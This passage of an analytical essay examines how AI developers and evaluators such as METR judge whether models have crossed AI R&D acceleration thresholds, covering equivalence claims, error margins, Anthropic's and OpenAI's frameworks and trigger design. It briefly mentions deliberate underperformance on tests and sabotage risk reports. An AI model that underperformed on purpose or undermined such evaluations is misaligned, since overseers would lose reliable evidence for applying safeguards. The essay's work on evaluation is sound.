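People helped with both the C compiler and the port. Carlini designed the compiler's tests, and Sumner changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5 per cent. If a company made five attempts and published only the best, the rate could be as low as 1 per cent.

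How much human help and repeated attempts matter depends on the threshold. If the threshold is about the pace of progress, supervised work counts in full, because researchers who direct AI agents are part of how AI speeds up research. If the system has to "fully substitute" for the staff, every correction Sumner made is evidence that it falls short. If the threshold is about break-ins, a single success may be all an attacker needs. Evaluators can therefore often accept that a system achieved a feat, provided they record who helped and how many attempts it took.

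### Whether feat A is as hard as feat B

Two feats that seem equally hard can differ in difficulty for the AI system being tested. GPT-5, for example, always solved some of METR's tasks and never solved others that take people about as long. An evaluator who matches feats by human time alone risks picking such a pair.

The argument only needs feat A to be at least as hard as feat B, so a wide margin can make up for poor measurement. Suppose the estimated human time for each feat could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the errors go in opposite directions, the ratio is off by 2.3², or about 5.3. If A seems to take people ten times as long as B, it would still take longer after that correction. The margin doesn't help if the two feats involve different kinds of work. The port of Bun would have taken people thousands of hours, but it may be weak evidence of whether Claude can choose a good research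 question in an afternoon.

Sometimes the evaluator can avoid the comparison by testing the system on B directly. An equivalence claim is useful mainly when B is too expensive to repeat, has no reliable test, or is already in the training data, but these are also the cases in which the claim is hardest to check.

### From the reference feat to the dangerous ability

Most reference feats in software have a clear test of success, which much of research lacks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. So a system that could write all of a company's training software might still be poor at deciding what to train.

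But abilities tend to improve together, and weaknesses in judgement may not last. In METR's November tests, its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Until those trends are clearer, inferring research ability from an engineering feat is probably the weakest step in the argument, unless B itself includes choosing goals and judging results that no program can check.

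### Arguing from failure to safety

Companies have more often argued that a system lacks the dangerous ability because it can't achieve B. Anthropic's former checkpoint of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours worked this way.

An evaluator needs a different reference feat to infer danger from success than to infer safety from failure. B has to be sufficient for the dangerous ability in the first case, which favours a hard feat, and necessary for it in the second, which favours an easy one. A system that can't fix a simple bug almost certainly can't run a research department, but one that can fix it may still be far from doing so. If the evaluator uses a stand-in for B, it has to be at least as hard as B when success is taken as evidence of danger. When failure is taken as evidence of safety, the stand-in has to be no harder than B, because a system that fails at something harder may still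 be able to do B.

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposes that it must be very implausible for an AI system to fail such a test and still triple the pace of software progress (progress from better methods instead of more computing power). For instance, a company might set ten AI research tasks and argue that a system unable to do five of them on its own can't speed up research much.

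The failure also has to reflect a lack of ability. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One was best-of-N prompting, which generates several answers and keeps the best. Without it, a model that usually needs several attempts can look incapable. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

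A more serious problem is that AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it alone. In November 2026, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions, entirely on its own, to the central steps of training a model. A company that judged safety by whether AI could do research fully autonomously would have concluded that it was safe while its pace of progress doubled.

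Easier tests avoid this mistake, but AI systems soon pass them. Once a system passes, the tests no longer provide evidence that it is safe, though passing doesn't prove it is dangerous. The company then has to write harder tests or find another kind of evidence.

### What an error costs in time

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, an error in an equivalence claim can be converted into months:

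shift in crossing date = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, shifts the reported date of the crossing about 4 months earlier or later. An evaluator who overestimates the difficulty of the reference feat will report the crossing too late.

| Error factor | Example of an error this large | Shift if horizons double every 3.6 months | Shift if they double every 7 months |
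|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One loose comparison | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 2.3 | A systematic error in METR's human times | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| 8.5 | Epoch AI's highest estimate for gotree against its lowest | 11 months | 22 months |
| 80 | COCOMO II's estimate for Bun against Sumner's | 23 months | 44 months |

The 8.5-fold error is an extreme case, in which the evaluator picks one end of Epoch AI's range and the true value is at the other. Choosing the geometric middle, about 5.8 weeks, limits the error to a factor of 2.9, or 5.6 months in either direction. A chain of comparisons can produce a larger error, since three successive errors of a factor of two in the same direction add up to almost 11 months.

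These figures are based on the assumptions that the threshold corresponds to a fixed time horizon at a fixed success rate, that an error in human time changes the apparent horizon by the same factor, and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a figure from a news report. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, the 11 months would become 10. The formula doesn't apply to thresholds for the pace of progress, where the error is in the measured speed-up.

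Whether four months is a long delay depends on how often the company runs evaluations. Anthropic's October 2024 policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A four-month delay fits within that interval, but an 11-month delay lasts almost two intervals. After 11 months, the system's horizon would be more than eight times the length that should have triggered the safeguards.

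### Anthropic's determinations in February and August 2026

Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which is full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. This had become harder and more subjective to judge. The model had reached the top of Anthropic's existing evaluations, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the job. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February risk report also relied on unpublished internal tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration.

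Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the research staff and had all said the model couldn't do the job, up to 17 per cent of the staff could have disagreed. A larger sample would have reduced that uncertainty, but not the risk that most of the staff were wrong.

METR (2026) also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer choices when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right, but its published argument didn't establish it.

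By August, Anthropic was assessing the pace of progress instead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that automated research was accelerating. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded that progress had not yet doubled, but with less confidence than before.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the same report with the private one, which was less reassuring. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more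 informative than "less than two".

The difference between an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2 is far smaller than the likely error. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could therefore have judged the danger correctly while misjudging whether the models had crossed the threshold.

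### METR's assessment in November

Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

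The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. There is about a 40 per cent chance that the true ratio is above 2, if the interval is treated loosely as a probability distribution. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

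Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. An evaluator would put the speed-up well below 2 if they believed the first explanation, but could keep the higher figure if they believed the second.

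METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check whether the redacted evidence supports the estimate of "about two" more strongly than the benchmark scores do.

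*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows how much the result depends on which models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An earlier Anthropic system card, a document published with a new model, gave an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. Someone who saw only public models could reasonably argue that there had been one large jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

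In a securities filing that week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Later in November, Anthropic reportedly judged that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its conclusion had changed from "not met" to "met" in about three months, while the main published estimates stayed close to 2. Near a threshold, a small change in the evidence, or in how a company reads an uncertain estimate, can determine whether the company judges the threshold met.

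### OpenAI and the size of a generation

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement raises a similar difficulty, because one way to reach it is to sustain "generational improvement" at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Critics object that OpenAI has no metric for deciding whether two improvements are equivalent and hasn't specified how many months "several" means.

OpenAI's example of a generation, the step from o1 to o3, helps only a little in judging whether a later step is equally large. Suppose that step raised a benchmark score from 60 to 80 per cent, and a later model raises it from 80 to 90. The later step adds half as many points, but both steps halve the number of wrong answers. OpenAI could therefore count the later step as a full generation or as half of one. If counting it as a full generation gave a fivefold speed-up, counting it as half would give a speed-up of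 two and a half times.

The test may also come too late. If progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for six months, OpenAI will have made as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 rate would have produced before it confirms that it has crossed the threshold. The other route to Critical, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI's framework includes no benchmark for it.

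OpenAI has had less outside help judging its self-improvement threshold than its other thresholds. Its GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance in tests, but none for self-improvement.

One proposed replacement is to halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that a leading conference will accept. This threshold is much more precise, and a company could test it before a fivefold acceleration began. But it depends on two months of software tasks being equivalent to two months of research. If that equivalence is off by a factor of 2.3, the halt comes about four months too early or too late.

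### Fixing the reference feat and its test

Agreeing on a reference feat and an acceptance test in advance would prevent a company from changing the standard after seeing a result. The agreement would have to cover the tools, human help, budget, number of attempts and required success rate.

For a compiler, the test might require it to build an unmodified Linux kernel and miscompile fewer than one in 10,000 new random programs. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator would have to test about 30,000 programs without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Carlini's published compiler would have failed at once, leaving no room to argue over whether a 99 per cent pass rate on other tests was close enough.

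Developers can train models on tasks similar to those in a fixed test, so private or newly written tests are better. A clearly defined test can also fail to indicate the dangerous ability. AI systems may pass a fixed test within months, so evaluators need several reference feats of increasing difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues describe abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure", and the best systems are now close to the limits of many older tests.

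### Ranges, cautious triggers and outside judges

Reporting several measures as a range shows how much a conclusion depends on one of them. Comparing the port of Bun with the C compiler gives these ratios:

| Measure | Port ÷ compiler |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2.9 to 10.1 |
| COCOMO II person-months | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| AI cost | 8.3 |

The lowest ratio is below 1, so these measures together don't establish that the port was at least as hard. But that result depends on the COCOMO II estimate that treats Claude as an automatic translator. Without that estimate, every ratio would be above 1, even though the port was probably easier. All three measures reflect the amount of work more than the chance of success, so a useful range should include at least one measure of how often AI systems succeed.

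Companies can also trigger safeguards at the cautious end of the range. Davidson regards a threefold speed-up in software progress as dangerous but would have companies pause at a twofold one unless they already had protective measures. If an estimated time horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, a company could act when the estimate reaches the threshold divided by 2.3. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the company would then act between zero and about nine months early. It would not act late unless the error exceeded that factor, but on average it would take precautions more than four months before they were needed.

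Anthropic has already taken a similar approach. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore wrote one for Opus 4.6, even though it judged that model to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold. This approach works best for precautions that are much less burdensome than stopping development.

Outside judges have less to gain from a convenient answer. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. This permission matters because METR thought Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration overall. METR could hardly have discovered the difference without access to the private version.

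But independent judges can still disagree about what counts as twice the progress. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the assessment, and its published estimates covered almost a threefold range. Outside judges are most useful if they can publish their own estimate and choose which evidence to examine, instead of only checking the company's calculation.

### Measuring research speed-up directly

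Since the danger comes from faster AI research, companies could measure the speed-up directly instead of using a programming feat. They would then avoid the uncertain inference from engineering ability to research ability. They would still need an equivalence claim, because they would have to decide when two amounts of progress are equal.

Measurements at Anthropic show how much depends on the unit:

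| What changed | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Growth rate of the benchmark score | 1.9 |
| Individual researchers' productivity from coding agents | More than 2 |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 |
| Researchers' speed, inferred from overall progress | About 10 |
| Speed-up that staff reported informally | About 12 |

The eightfold increase in code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implied that individual researchers' productivity had more than doubled. The estimate of about 10 comes from Cotra, who also gives the staff's own figure of 12.

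Cotra's estimate can be reconstructed from Anthropic's example, in which doubling the rate of progress raises a year's growth in effective compute from 9-fold to 81-fold. If computation still grows 3-fold, better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain instead of the usual 3-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a common economic model, the output of research is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute:

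R = √L × √C

If compute for experiments (C) stays the same, tripling the output (R) requires nine times as much labour (L). Cotra allows for some uncertainty in the numbers and gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises her rough estimate to 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Much of this depends on labour and compute having equal exponents. If labour had an exponent of two thirds instead of a half, tripling the output would take only about 5.2 times as much labour.

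A tenfold speed-up in researchers' work and a twofold speed-up in AI progress may describe the same situation. An evaluator therefore has to convert a measurement into the threshold's unit before comparing the two.

People's reports of their own speed-up need similar care. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten. The engineer worked ten times as fast, but the gain in value may be tiny if nobody would have wanted the chart without AI. Controlled trials, by contrast, can understate the speed-up. METR (2026) found that its trial with software developers was missing tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, and perhaps the keenest users of AI, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

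Benchmark indices cover more of what matters, but they depend on the assumption that equal intervals on the scale represent equal gains in ability. Epoch AI's study of acceleration used item response theory to place models on one scale, with the zero and the unit set by a benchmark question of median difficulty. Suppose three models released a year apart have abilities of 0, 1 and 3. The gains are 1 and 2, so progress doubled in the second year. If we take the square roots of the abilities, the gains are 1 and 0.73, so progress slowed. Both scales rank the models identically, and if we adjust the formula to match, both predict the same test results.

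A more natural unit is the computing power needed to reach a given ability. If a company normally halves this requirement every year, it falls to an eighth in three years. Davidson's warning sign is the same eightfold reduction within 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. Companies could measure the reduction by using new methods to train smaller models until they match an older one.

Computing power has a true zero, so ratios between amounts of it are meaningful. The equivalence claim is now that the new model is as capable as the old one. That is easier to defend than an equivalence between a compiler and a research department, because the company can give both models the same tests. But a new model might match an old one in programming and be worse at judging research ideas. The measured progress would then depend on the choice of tests, so the company should use a wide range of them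 and report how the result changes when it leaves some out.

### False alarms, missed crossings and judgement

How much evidence should trigger safeguards depends on what each kind of error would cost. If a false alarm costs C and a missed crossing costs M, acting is worthwhile once the probability of a crossing is above

C / (C + M)

If missing a crossing would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of a crossing reaches about 9 per cent. The engineering argument about the port of Bun gives a probability of 38 per cent, which would be more than enough. If the two errors were equally bad, that argument would not be enough on its own.

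A cautious trigger has drawbacks too. If a company acts when the probability that a threshold has been crossed is exactly 9 per cent, about ten alarms in eleven are false. Each could delay useful products or safety research, and repeated false alarms may lead managers to weaken the policy. Triggering OpenAI's Critical level, which can halt development, therefore needs stronger evidence than requiring an extra risk report or better monitoring. A sensible policy would begin less disruptive precautions early and require more evidence for the others.

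No formula can supply the probability, which is one reason to prefer judgement to a fixed metric. METR's reviewers could agree with Anthropic's February conclusion while rejecting its survey as weak evidence. In the autumn they could weigh interviews, staffing and unpublished training data against a benchmark score whose versions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Somebody would have had to choose one of those versions to base a rule on the score, even if the rule looked objective. Judges can also notice that a feat was a translation, or that a model had been exposed to the answer before.

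But judgement is easier to bias, especially when the judge works for a company that would have to slow down. A fixed metric can limit this if it can be used to start an outside review but not to end one. For example, a company could agree in advance that any credible estimate above 1.5 times the old pace would bring in reviewers with access to its internal data. The 1.97 in Anthropic's private August figures would have met that condition, whether the company believed the true figure was above or below 2.
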